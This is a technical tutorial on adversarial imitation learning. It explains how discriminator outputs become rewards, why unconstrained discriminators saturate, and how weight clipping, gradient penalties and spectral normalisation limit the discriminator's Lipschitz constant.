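# Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation for reward discriminators in adversarial imitation

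## How a discriminator becomes a reward, and what a Lipschitz constraint is

Adversarial imitation learning methods train a controller, often for a simulated or real robot, to reproduce recorded behaviour. A neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the recordings from the controller's behaviour, and the controller learns from a reward computed from the discriminator's output. That output can change abruptly between nearby inputs, so practitioners often use techniques from image generation to limit how fast it can change. This limit amounts to a Lipschitz constraint.

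### Learning from demonstrations

At each step of a control task, the agent observes a state s, such as a robot's joint angles and velocities, and its policy picks an action a, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to the next state. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also returns a reward, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of the rewards over time. Most algorithms discount that sum by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. In a worked example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting favours reaching the reward sooner.

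In imitation learning, the learner has no access to the environment's reward, only to demonstrations, which are sequences of state-action pairs from an expert (a human operator or, often, another trained policy). The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the state. A small error can take the policy to a state the demonstrations do not cover, where its predictions are worse, so the errors compound. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, observe that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. The older alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, first looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Many of its algorithms need a lot of computation because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time they update the reward estimate.

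### The GAIL loop

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is modelled on the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. GAIL replaces the generator with a policy and the images with state-action pairs.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it produces.
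2. Update the discriminator on a mixture of these pairs and pairs from the demonstrations.
3. Use the updated discriminator to compute a learned reward for each of the policy's pairs.
4. Improve the policy with a reinforcement learning step on those rewards, then go back to step 1.

For step 4 Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that restricts how far the policy can move in one update. Step 2 is ordinary binary classification. The discriminator computes an unbounded number h(s,a), the logit, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability D = 1/(1+exp(-h)) that the pair came from the expert. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

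L = -E_expert[log D(s,a)] - E_policy[log(1 - D(s,a))]

where each E is an average over pairs from the source named beside it. The first term falls when D is high on the expert's pairs, and the second when D is low on the policy's.

A perfect discriminator's output can serve as a reward because it measures how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the policy does. If a pair has density p in the expert's data and q in the policy's, its contribution to the loss, -p log D - q log(1 - D), is smallest at D = p/(p+q), which makes the logit h = log(p/q). Once the expert and the policy behave alike, D = 1/2 and h = 0 everywhere. Ho and Ermon proved that a policy trained against a perfect discriminator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions of state-action pairs, which is zero only when they coincide. A real discriminator only approximates the ratio,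 sometimes badly, because it has a finite set of demonstrations and gets limited training in each round.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a 3D humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations. The comparison also depends on data preparation. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, as Ho and Ermon had, and noted that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete.

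The loop has changed little since. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applied it to a seven-billion-parameter robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The "expert" was a stronger policy that supplied only recordings, and the discriminator took only eight joint positions as input. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the share of attempts that succeeded at some point rose from 26.2% to 76.6%.

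### Three rewards and one convention

Three formulas for the learned reward are in common use: -log(1-D), log D, and the logit h itself. Since h = log D - log(1-D), the third is the sum of the other two. With natural logarithms they take these values:

| D | -log(1-D) | log D | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | -4.61 | -4.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | -2.30 | -2.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | -0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.30 | -0.11 | 2.20 |
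| 0.99 | 4.61 | -0.01 | 4.60 |

All three rewards increase with D, so they rank single state-action pairs identically. Their signs differ, which matters when the policy can influence episode length. Every extra step increases the return under -log(1-D), which is always positive, while log D is always negative, so the policy gains by ending the episode early.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Against this looping policy, a perfect discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. Under -log(1-D) with γ = 0.99, the expert's route gets a return of about 1.78 and the looping route about 2.44, so the policy does better by not imitating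 the expert. They also ran an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every pair on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The constant reward of 0.69 per step was enough to reach about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. A good score under this formula is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

Their remedy adds an artificial state after every episode ends and lets the discriminator learn a reward for it, so that stopping no longer has a fixed value of zero. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare such design choices. Where episodes vary in length, -log(1-D) did much better than the other formulas, but adding the artificial state removed this advantage. The logit then worked best with demonstrations from trained policies,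 and -log(1-D) worked best with human ones.

Here D always means the probability that a pair comes from the expert. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) use the same convention, but the literature is not consistent. In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is the probability that the pair comes from the policy, and the policy minimises a cost of log D, which is a reward of -log(1-D) in the notation used here. Kostrikov and colleagues write their loss in Ho and Ermon's notation and their rewards in the opposite one.

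*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) contains an error that is especially easy to copy. The text labels expert samples as positive, but Equation 1 applies -log(1-D) to the expert's pairs and -log D to the policy's, which trains D towards zero on the expert. Combining that equation with the paper's reward, -log(1-D), would reward the policy for looking unlike the expert. Terminology is also inconsistent between papers. Kostrikov and colleagues use "saturating" for log D, while Blondé and colleagues use it for -log(1-D). It is best to go by the formula and to check that D is above one half on a batch of demonstrations.

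### A number in place of a gradient

In an image GAN, the generator's output goes straight into the discriminator D, and both are differentiable. Training can therefore compute how D's output changes with each pixel and pass this gradient, which is the generator's only training signal, back to the generator's weights.

A policy's actions affect later states through the environment, and the learner usually does not have the environment's equations to differentiate. Sampling actions at random also breaks the chain of derivatives. GAIL therefore uses the discriminator's output as a reward, as if the environment had supplied it. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning needs only samples of the reward, which may have no derivative and no known formula.

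This weakens the most obvious argument for borrowing smoothness constraints from GANs. If the policy never receives the discriminator's gradient, a badly behaved gradient cannot harm it directly. Any harm must come through the reward values and what the learning algorithm computes from them, so it depends a good deal on the algorithm.

### From on-policy to off-policy imitation

The original GAIL trains on-policy, which means each update uses pairs from the current policy and then discards them. Kostrikov and colleagues report that about 200 expert transitions can be enough on most of the standard simulated tasks, but training can take as many as 25 million environment steps. Replacing TRPO with the related algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) reduced this to roughly 10 million in one of their comparisons, which is still far too many for most physical robots.

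Off-policy algorithms keep past transitions in a store, the replay buffer, and train on random draws from it. This creates a difficulty. The rewards that followed an old action reflect what an older policy went on to do, so simply adding them up does not measure the current one. The algorithm instead trains a value function Q(s,a), an estimate of the discounted sum of future learned rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the current policy from then on. For a stored transition from s to s', training moves Q(s,a) towards the target

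r(s,a) + γ Q(s', π(s'))

where r is the learned reward and π(s') is the action the current policy would take in s'. The target contains another estimate by the same function, and this is what bootstrapping means. It makes learning faster, since nothing has to wait for the end of an episode. It also lets errors travel: a wrong reward at one pair distorts the value there, then the values of the pairs that lead to it, and so on backwards.

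Two groups independently moved adversarial imitation to this setting in 2018. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (Blondé and Kalousis, 2018) introduced Sample-efficient Adversarial Mimic (SAM), and Kostrikov and colleagues introduced Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC). SAM builds on DDPG, and DAC builds on DDPG's successor, TD3. Both DDPG and TD3 train a policy that outputs one definite action per state by following the slope of Q with respect to that action.

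In both methods the discriminator also trains on the replay buffer, so its negative examples come from a mixture of past policies. In principle, each stored pair should carry a weight that corrects for its age. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because the densities are hard to estimate and the weighted updates might have high variance, and they found that the algorithm worked well without them. They also recompute the reward of each stored transition with the latest discriminator whenever they draw it. Even so, the value function is fitting a reward that keeps changing.

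SAM reached expert performance with one or two orders of magnitude fewer environment steps than GAIL on five simulated tasks, the hardest of which was a two-legged walker. DAC cut the number of steps by a factor of ten on average. Blondé and Kalousis say, however, that SAM generally takes more wall-clock time. Orsini and colleagues later found that three other off-policy algorithms also needed far fewer steps than PPO.

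Zhu and Wang mix the two regimes, training their discriminator on the four most recent batches of data and their policy on only the current one.

SAM and DAC both added a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss. Blondé and Kalousis credit it with further improving stability. Kostrikov and colleagues give a more specific reason, that a discriminator trained off-policy can easily overfit its data. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether the penalty is necessary.

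With a value function, the discriminator's gradient affects the policy indirectly. The policy follows the gradient of Q, and Q is fitted to sums of learned rewards, so a reward that changes abruptly is likely to produce a value function that does too. The learned reward is also a differentiable function of the action, so its gradient can be added directly to the policy update. Blondé and Kalousis tried this and dropped it. The reward's gradient points towards whatever looks most expert-like at the current step, and it interfered with learning from later rewards.

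### What the Lipschitz constant measures

A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for every two inputs x and x',

|f(x) - f(x')| ≤ K ‖x - x'‖

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest K for which |f(x) - f(x')| ≤ K‖x - x'‖ for every x and x'. In imitation learning, x is usually a state and an action joined into one vector, and ‖x - x'‖ is the Euclidean distance. The function f may be the logit, the probability D or the learned reward, each of which has its own constant. If the logit is 1 at one state-action pair and 4 at another pair 0.5 away, the ratio is 3/0.5 = 6, so the logit's constant is at least 6.

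When f is differentiable, the condition is easier to work with as a bound on the gradient. On a convex region (one with no holes or dents), f is K-Lipschitz exactly when the length of its gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖, never exceeds K. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the region, not the typical slope, so one narrow spike in an otherwise flat reward is enough to make it very large.

The definition above is global because it covers all pairs of inputs in the function's domain. Blondé and colleagues also call f locally K-Lipschitz over a region if every point in it has a neighbourhood on which the inequality holds. For example, x² has no Lipschitz constant over the whole number line, since its slope 2x grows without limit, but between -1 and 1 its constant is 2. Spectral normalisation bounds the network's constant globally, including for inputs that no policy or expert ever visits.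 A gradient penalty penalises the slope only at sampled points, so any constraint it achieves is local to them.

The constant also has units, because it measures change in output per unit of input. If a position in metres is the only input and the constant is 3, rewriting the position in centimetres makes it 0.03, though neither the robot nor the reward has changed. Real inputs mix angles, velocities and torques, and the Euclidean distance combines them despite their different units. Many implementations first rescale each observation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which multiplies the slope along that coordinate by its original standard deviation. If the implementation keeps updating those statistics from the policy's own data, the scale drifts during training, so a fixed limit on the slope corresponds to a changing limit in the original units. Orsini and colleagues found that in some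 environments, including the four-legged Ant, the effect of a regulariser depended strongly on how they normalised the observations. A limit of 1 on the Lipschitz constant is therefore fully specified only when the scale of the inputs is also given.

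## How an unconstrained discriminator fails as a reward

The logit equals log(p/q) only if the discriminator can estimate both densities. With few demonstrations and a flexible network, the discriminator can lower its loss further by completely separating the two sets of samples. The learned reward then becomes nearly flat around the policy's behaviour and rises steeply close to the demonstrations, so it gives the policy little information about how to improve.

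### Separable data and growing logits

Demonstrations are often few relative to the size of the network. Blondé and colleagues use at most ten demonstrations and keep one step in twenty, which leaves about 500 expert pairs. Their discriminator has two hidden layers of 100 units each. For the simulated humanoid, with 376 state dimensions and 17 action dimensions, the network has about 50,000 weights, or about 100 per expert pair.

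Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, derived the optimal discriminator D for a finite sample. At each sampled point, it outputs the fraction of samples there that are real. Continuous measurements such as joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so in imitation learning D would be 1 at every expert pair and 0 at every policy pair. Everywhere else its value is arbitrary, because the loss depends only on the samples. A real network falls somewhat short of this optimum because its capacity and training are limited.

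More data would not necessarily help. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) analyses the full distributions rather than samples. If the real and generated data lie in separate regions, or on thin surfaces that merely cross each other, a perfect discriminator exists whose gradient is zero almost everywhere on both, however close together the surfaces are. Arjovsky and Bottou also trained an image generator for up to 25 epochs, froze it and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even when the generated images were already very good.

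Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) repeated this test in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, using adversarial motion priors (AMP). AMP is a relative of GAIL for animated characters, and it compares transitions between states. They used 74 motion clips to train a humanoid to walk, froze the policy after 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, and retrained the discriminator with a cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy reached 1.0 within 75 iterations. Both D's gradient and its value on the policy's motions fell to zero. However, a frozen policy is an easier target than one still learning, and AMP with a gradient penalty performed comparably to their own non-adversarial method. They consider it an open question why adversarial methods work as well as they do.

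Training does not stop at perfect accuracy either. Once a network classifies every sample correctly, scaling up its last layer moves every logit further from zero and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimises it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) calculated in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, after t steps of gradient descent, a linear classifier's weights have grown in proportion to log t and its loss has fallen as 1/t. That growth is slow, but Kostrikov and colleagues and Blondé and colleagues both use Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Its steps need not shrink as the gradient does, so logits can grow considerably faster.

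A discriminator can still separate the policy's data from the expert's as the policy improves, because its training labels even successful episodes as negative examples. According to *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), the discriminator then has to rely on incidental details of the demonstrations, and successful episodes can receive rewards as low as failed ones. *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022) gives the example of a state-action pair that matches the expert's except for a small difference in velocity. GAIL's discriminator would still give it a low reward, even though the policy may be imitating the expert very well.

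### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number x, all the expert's data are at x = 0, all the policy's data are at x = 1, and the logit is h(x) = s(0.5 - x). Here s is the steepness of the logit, and therefore its Lipschitz constant. The discriminator classifies every sample correctly with either s = 2 or s = 20, but the cross-entropy loss is 0.63 for s = 2 and 0.00009 for s = 20, so training favours the steeper function.

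The reward -log(1-D) equals log(1 + exp(h)), which gives these values:

| x | Reward, s = 2 | Reward, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (policy) | 0.3133 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9 | 0.3711 | 0.00034 |
| 0.6 | 0.598 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.4 | 0.798 | 2.127 |
| 0.0 (expert) | 1.313 | 10.000 |

If the policy moves from 1 to 0.9, its reward rises by about 0.058 when s = 2 but by only about 0.0003 when s = 20, so the gentler discriminator increases the reward about 200 times more for the same improvement. The slope of the reward has magnitude sD, which is about 22,000 times larger at the expert than at the policy when s = 20, but only 2.7 times larger when s = 2. Using the logit as the reward would avoid the flat region in this example, although it has other disadvantages.

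In this example the reward rises steadily from the policy to the expert. But with hundreds of input dimensions, the demonstrations are scattered points, and the loss does not determine the reward between them. High reward can be confined to a narrow region, or peak, around each point.

A policy can sometimes learn from a difference as small as 0.0003. Zhu and Wang divide the differences between returns by their standard deviation, which would enlarge it to a normal size, but would also enlarge the discriminator's errors by the same factor. When Diwan and colleagues tested AMP's discriminator on expert data with increasing amounts of added noise, its average output fell with distance from the demonstrations, but the outputs at any one distance varied widely relative to their average. Variation like this can easily hide small improvements. If the reward is exactly constant and episodes have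 a fixed length, the expected policy gradient is zero, and only sampling noise changes the policy.

### From reward peaks to the policy

Blondé and colleagues describe an overfitting cascade. The discriminator overfits to the demonstrations, which creates peaks in the reward. These create peaks in the value function, and the policy then overfits to them. They point out that a peaked reward is hard to optimise even if every peak is exactly on the expert's data, because it is effectively a sparse reward.

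How much a peak affects the value function depends on how the algorithm estimates value. If the algorithm adds up the rewards the policy received until the end of the episode, a single peak is one term among perhaps a thousand, so an episode that hits it has nearly the same total as a similar episode that misses it. Averaging over many episodes reduces the effect further.

With one-step bootstrapping, the target contains only one actual reward, and the rest is the value function's own estimate. Suppose Q is too high by 5 at the next state and action. With γ = 0.99, the target for the current pair is too high by 4.95, and the error for the pair before that will be 4.90. No later rewards enter the target to correct the mistake. The policy makes this worse because it prefers actions with high Q, including those whose Q is wrongly high.

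With unlimited data and an exact value function, both methods would give the same answer, including the peaks. They differ in how they handle estimation errors. Blondé and colleagues use an intermediate method, with ten actual rewards in each target before the bootstrapped term. They also show that errors in the learned reward add to the usual errors of the value function at every step. If the reward is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction at every step, the value is wrong by 10 when γ = 0.99.

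The last stage of the cascade is the policy. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced TD3, warns that deterministic policies, which choose a single action in each state, can overfit to narrow peaks in the value estimate. A policy that samples from a range of actions is less vulnerable, because a peak much narrower than that range contributes little to its average return. Blondé and colleagues note that this protection disappears if the range shrinks to almost nothing during training.

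TD3 partly addresses the problem by adding a little random noise to the action in the bootstrapped term, so that similar actions get similar values. DAC inherits this technique, and Blondé and colleagues also use it. However, it smooths the value function only with respect to the action and leaves the reward term r(s,a) as peaked as before. Limiting the slope of the reward itself acts earlier in the cascade, and under some conditions it also provably bounds the slope of the value function.

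### Negative examples from old policies

Off-policy training adds another problem because the discriminator's negative examples come from a mixture of past policies, while its reward trains only the current one.

This can even reverse the sign of the reward. Suppose the current policy visits a certain state-action pair four times as often as the expert does. On fresh data, the best discriminator would give D = 0.2 and a logit of -1.39, which discourages the policy from visiting the pair. But suppose that only a tenth of the buffer comes from the current policy, and that older policies never visited the pair. The pair is then 0.4 times as common in the buffer as in the demonstrations, so D is 0.71 and the logit is +0.92. The reward now encourages the policy to visit the pair even more, although it already visits it too often. This error corrects itself as new data replace the old.

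The buffer also has the advantage that the mixture can change more slowly than the policy, because successive versions of the buffer contain mostly the same data. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses buffers in the discriminator's training partly to make the reward more stable. But as Blondé and colleagues point out, each update uses only a small random batch, and successive batches can differ considerably. They reduce this variation by combining batches from 16 parallel workers, which gives 1,024 pairs per update.

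### A reward that changes during training

The reward also changes while the value function is being fitted to it. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the policy stays at x = 1 while s grows from 2 to 20. Its reward per step falls from 0.31 to 0.00005. With γ = 0.99, the value of staying there indefinitely falls from about 31 to 0.005.

Recomputing stored rewards with the latest discriminator changes only the reward term of the target. The bootstrapped term still reflects earlier rewards, because the value function learned from them. In the set-up of Blondé and colleagues, this term comes from a copy of the value function that moves 0.5% of the way towards the current version at each update, so it takes about 140 updates to close half of any gap between the two.

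Training on-policy does not stop the rewards from changing. Diwan and colleagues used AMP, which trains on-policy, and froze the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples while they continued to train the discriminator. The rewards for the frozen policy varied widely, though less when it had trained for longer before the freeze. *C-GAIL* also concludes that GAIL cannot converge to the desired equilibrium, and reports that GAIL's training loss oscillates in practice.

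Blondé and colleagues tried two ways of rescaling to handle the large changes in reward scale. One standardises returns using running statistics of past returns, and the other, Pop-Art, adapts the value function to targets of very different sizes. Neither improved on the baseline in 12-hour runs, and both did significantly worse on Hopper and Walker2d. They suggest this is because the running statistics include outdated rewards and slow the value function's adaptation to new ones.

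The baseline in this experiment already had a gradient penalty, so the result does not show what rescaling would do for an unconstrained discriminator. There is reason to doubt that it would be enough, because multiplying the reward by a constant or adding a constant to it changes neither the location of the peaks nor the ratio between the steepest and shallowest slopes. In the example with s = 20, that ratio would still be about 22,000.

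### Signs of the failure

The typical signs of this failure are near-perfect classification accuracy, logits that keep growing, and a nearly constant reward on the policy's data. The constant depends on the reward formula. In the example with s = 20, the reward at the policy is almost zero under -log(1-D), but about -10 under log D or the logit. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes the result as a low reward regardless of the input. The policy's return on the actual task then stays flat, or collapses after some initial progress. The size of the discriminator's gradient is more direct evidence.

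High discriminator accuracy alone is weak evidence that the reward is failing. It is normal at the start of training, because an untrained policy behaves unlike the expert. Zhu and Wang found that reducing accuracy does not necessarily help. With an unregularised discriminator that received both states and actions, accuracy approached 0.998 within a few steps and the robot's success rate was 25.4%, about the same as before training. Weaker discriminator training and softened labels lowered accuracy to between 0.7 and 0.8, but success remained at about 26%.

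A later version of the discriminator, which used only joint positions, had an accuracy of about 0.78 and also failed to improve the policy at first. When Zhu and Wang raised the policy's learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.00005, success reached 68.8% with the same type of discriminator. Their earlier runs also had low policy learning rates, so saturation may not have been the main reason for those failures. Several other settings differed between the runs, so the causes are hard to separate.

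Temporary progress on the task can be equally misleading. In another of their runs, the reward was random noise, and the success rate during training still peaked at 42%. A promising curve is therefore worth comparing with a run that has no discriminator.

### Survival bias

The sign of the reward can also make a policy fail, regardless of the reward's slope. Blondé and colleagues call the resulting preference for long or short episodes "survival bias".

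Kostrikov and colleagues showed this problem using a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations and the reward -log(1-D), the policy failed completely. DAC, with its learned reward for the artificial final state, quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

Adding the same constant to every reward is one way to tell survival bias from saturation. The reward's slope stays the same everywhere, so the flat regions and peaks remain, but longer episodes gain more than shorter ones, which changes the survival bias. When all episodes have the same length, every policy gains equally and there is no such bias. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, meets this condition because its episodes end only at the time limit. Blondé and colleagues found that -log(1-D) worked far better than the logit overall, but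 that the gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, as expected if survival bias explained part of it.

The two problems can also occur together. In the example with s = 20, a policy at x = 1 gets almost nothing per step under -log(1-D), so it gains little by prolonging the episode. Under log D or the logit it loses about 10 per step, and with γ = 0.99 it can avoid a discounted loss of up to 1,000 by ending the episode at once. Kostrikov and colleagues describe agents commonly learning to finish early under the logit reward at the start of training, when the discriminator easily recognises the policy's data. A gradient penalty can reduce the loss per step, but it does not determine the reward's sign, so the end of the episode still needs separate treatment.

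## Constraining the weights by clipping and spectral normalisation

Methods for limiting the discriminator's slope constrain either its weights or its gradient. The weight methods came first, as part of a new training objective for image GANs.

### The Wasserstein GAN

In theory, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but once two distributions stop overlapping, this divergence no longer depends on how far apart they are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. The divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, so moving the generated segment closer to the real one does not reduce the divergence until the two coincide.

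They replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of mass, this distance is the least work, mass times distance moved, needed to turn one pile into the other. For the two segments it equals |θ|, which falls steadily as they approach each other.

Computing the distance from this definition means searching over every possible way of moving the mass. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives the same number as the solution of a different problem:

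W(p, q) = max E_p[f(x)] - E_q[f(x)], over all 1-Lipschitz functions f

Here p and q are the two distributions, and f gives every point a score. The distance between p and q is the largest gap in mean score that any 1-Lipschitz f can produce. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) works through a case with all of p at x = 0 and all of q at x = 10. The gap is f(0) - f(10), which cannot exceed 10 because f changes by at most 1 per unit of x. The function f(x) = -x reaches that limit, so the distance is 10, which is also how far the mass has to move.

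A Wasserstein GAN uses a neural network, the Wasserstein discriminator, as f. The network has no sigmoid and is trained to maximise the gap between its mean scores on real and generated data. Without a limit on the slope, this gap has no maximum. In Chen's example, f(x) = -100x gives a gap of 1,000, and a steeper function would give a larger one. Ordinary networks have no such limit, so the method must impose one. The exact limit matters little for this purpose, since maximising over K-Lipschitz functions gives K times the Wasserstein distance.

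Arjovsky and colleagues argue that training the discriminator to convergence is safe with the constraint in place, because more training makes its gradient more reliable. They tested this on two separated Gaussian distributions. An ordinary GAN discriminator saturated, while the Wasserstein discriminator converged to a nearly linear function with a useful slope everywhere.

Some imitation methods train their reward model directly on this objective. One of them, *Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2025), reports strong results on simulated humanoids with as few as 20 expert transitions. SAM, DAC and GAIL use the cross-entropy loss instead, so the duality does not apply to them and a Lipschitz constraint only limits the slope of the logit.

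### Weight clipping

Arjovsky and colleagues imposed the constraint by clipping the weights. With their default settings, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 64 real samples and 64 generated ones.
2. Change the discriminator's weights by one small step that increases the gap between the two mean scores.
3. Set every weight above 0.01 to 0.01, and every weight below -0.01 to -0.01.
4. After five rounds of steps 1 to 3, update the generator once and start again.

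Clipping limits the slope because it limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, whose entries all lie between -c and c. If the input has length 1, the absolute values of its entries add up to at most √n, so each entry of the output has absolute value at most c√n. The output has m entries, so its length is at most c√(mn). The greatest factor by which W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, so the largest possible spectral norm is c√(mn).

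For a 256 by 256 layer with c = 0.01, the largest possible spectral norm is 2.56, reached when all entries equal 0.01. If the entries are 0.01 or -0.01 with random signs, the norm is only about c(√m + √n), or 0.32. Three such random layers shrink a signal to at most about 3% of its size, while three layers with the largest possible norm could enlarge it about 17 times. The clipping threshold therefore leaves the actual slope very uncertain, and the uncertainty grows with depth. For 12 layers of this width, the factors are about one millionth and 79,000.

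The clipping threshold also does not transfer between networks. The humanoid discriminator from the previous section has 393 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output. With the image setting of c = 0.01, the spectral norms of its three weight matrices are at most 1.98, 1.00 and 0.10, so its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 0.2 and its logit would be nearly flat.

Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. The weights can take a long time to reach their limits if c is large, and the gradients can vanish in a deep network if it is small. They kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well, and asked others to improve on it.

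### Why clipped discriminators become too simple

In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) studied how clipping affects the function a discriminator learns. They trained discriminators to optimality on several small artificial datasets, using real data plus Gaussian noise as the fixed "generated" data. The clipped discriminators captured only the crudest differences between the two distributions.

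A second experiment used 12-layer networks and clipping thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With each threshold, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Training also pushed most weights to one of the two ends of the permitted interval.

The optimal Wasserstein discriminator has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere on the data, so training always favours the steepest function the constraint allows. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is harmful under clipping. A clipped matrix stretches a vector most when its rows are all the same apart from their signs. Such a matrix has rank one and passes on only one feature of its input, so the discriminator cannot be steep and also use many features.

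Their measurements agree with this. In the first five layers of clipped image discriminators, a few singular values were much larger than the others. A generator trained against such a discriminator may match the real data in only a few respects. Similarly, in imitation, the policy could presumably earn a high reward by matching the expert on the few features that the discriminator still uses.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations using statistics of the current batch, reduces some of these problems. Gulrajani and colleagues do not claim that the problems always occur, but they saw similar ones with other limits on weight size, including weight decay.

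### Spectral normalisation

Miyato and colleagues constrain the spectral norm directly. Their method, spectral normalisation, stores an ordinary weight matrix W for each layer but computes the layer's output using W/σ(W), where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. The matrix that the network applies therefore has a spectral norm of exactly 1.

We can show that this bounds the whole network by following the difference between two inputs x and x' through the layers.

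1. A linear layer turns x into Wx + b and x' into Wx' + b. The bias b cancels in the difference, which becomes W(x - x'), with a length of at most σ(W)‖x - x'‖.
2. An activation function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), leaky ReLU or tanh acts on each coordinate separately and has a slope of at most 1. No coordinate of the difference can grow, so its length cannot grow either.
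3. Repeating these two steps for layers 1 to L gives |f(x) - f(x')| ≤ σ(W_L) × ... × σ(W_1) × ‖x - x'‖.

The product of the largest singular values is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If each of these singular values is 1, the network is 1-Lipschitz over the entire input space.

The proof assumes that the layers form a simple chain. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, its bound is the sum of their constants. A residual block, which outputs its input plus a correction, can have a constant of 2 even when the correction is 1-Lipschitz. Noise-Guided Transport compares the outputs of two networks, so its bound contains the sum of their constants.

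Spectral normalisation allows a layer to be steep and still use many features. A matrix whose singular values are all 1 satisfies the constraint just as well as a matrix of rank one, and Miyato and colleagues found that singular values were spread more widely under spectral normalisation than under clipping.

The division by σ(W) is part of the network, so the training algorithm differentiates through it. Multiplying the stored W by ten does not change the output, so the discriminator cannot keep lowering its cross-entropy loss on separable data by scaling up W, as an unconstrained discriminator can. Miyato and colleagues also show that the division adds a term to the gradient. When the loss favours a larger output from the layer, this term opposes further growth in the direction that W already stretches most.

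An earlier, similarly named method by Yoshida and Miyato adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared spectral norms to the loss (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026). Unlike spectral normalisation, this makes the norms smaller without fixing them at a particular value, so the resulting Lipschitz constant depends on λ and the data.

### Estimating the largest singular value

A full singular value decomposition at every update would be slow. Miyato and colleagues use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. Each layer keeps a vector u, initially random, and one round of the method has four steps:

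1. Compute Wᵀu and divide it by its length to get v.
2. Compute Wv and divide it by its length to get the new u.
3. Estimate the largest singular value as σ = uᵀWv.
4. Use W/σ in the network, and keep u for the next update.

The matrix W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] has singular values 3 and 1. If we start from u = (1, 0), the first round gives Wᵀu = (2, 1), which normalises to v = (0.894, 0.447). Then Wv = (2.236, 1.789), and its length, 2.864, is the first estimate of σ. The second round gives 2.998 and the third 2.99998. The estimate converges quickly because the largest singular value is three times the other. If the two were nearly equal, u would take many rounds to settle, although the estimate of σ could still be close.

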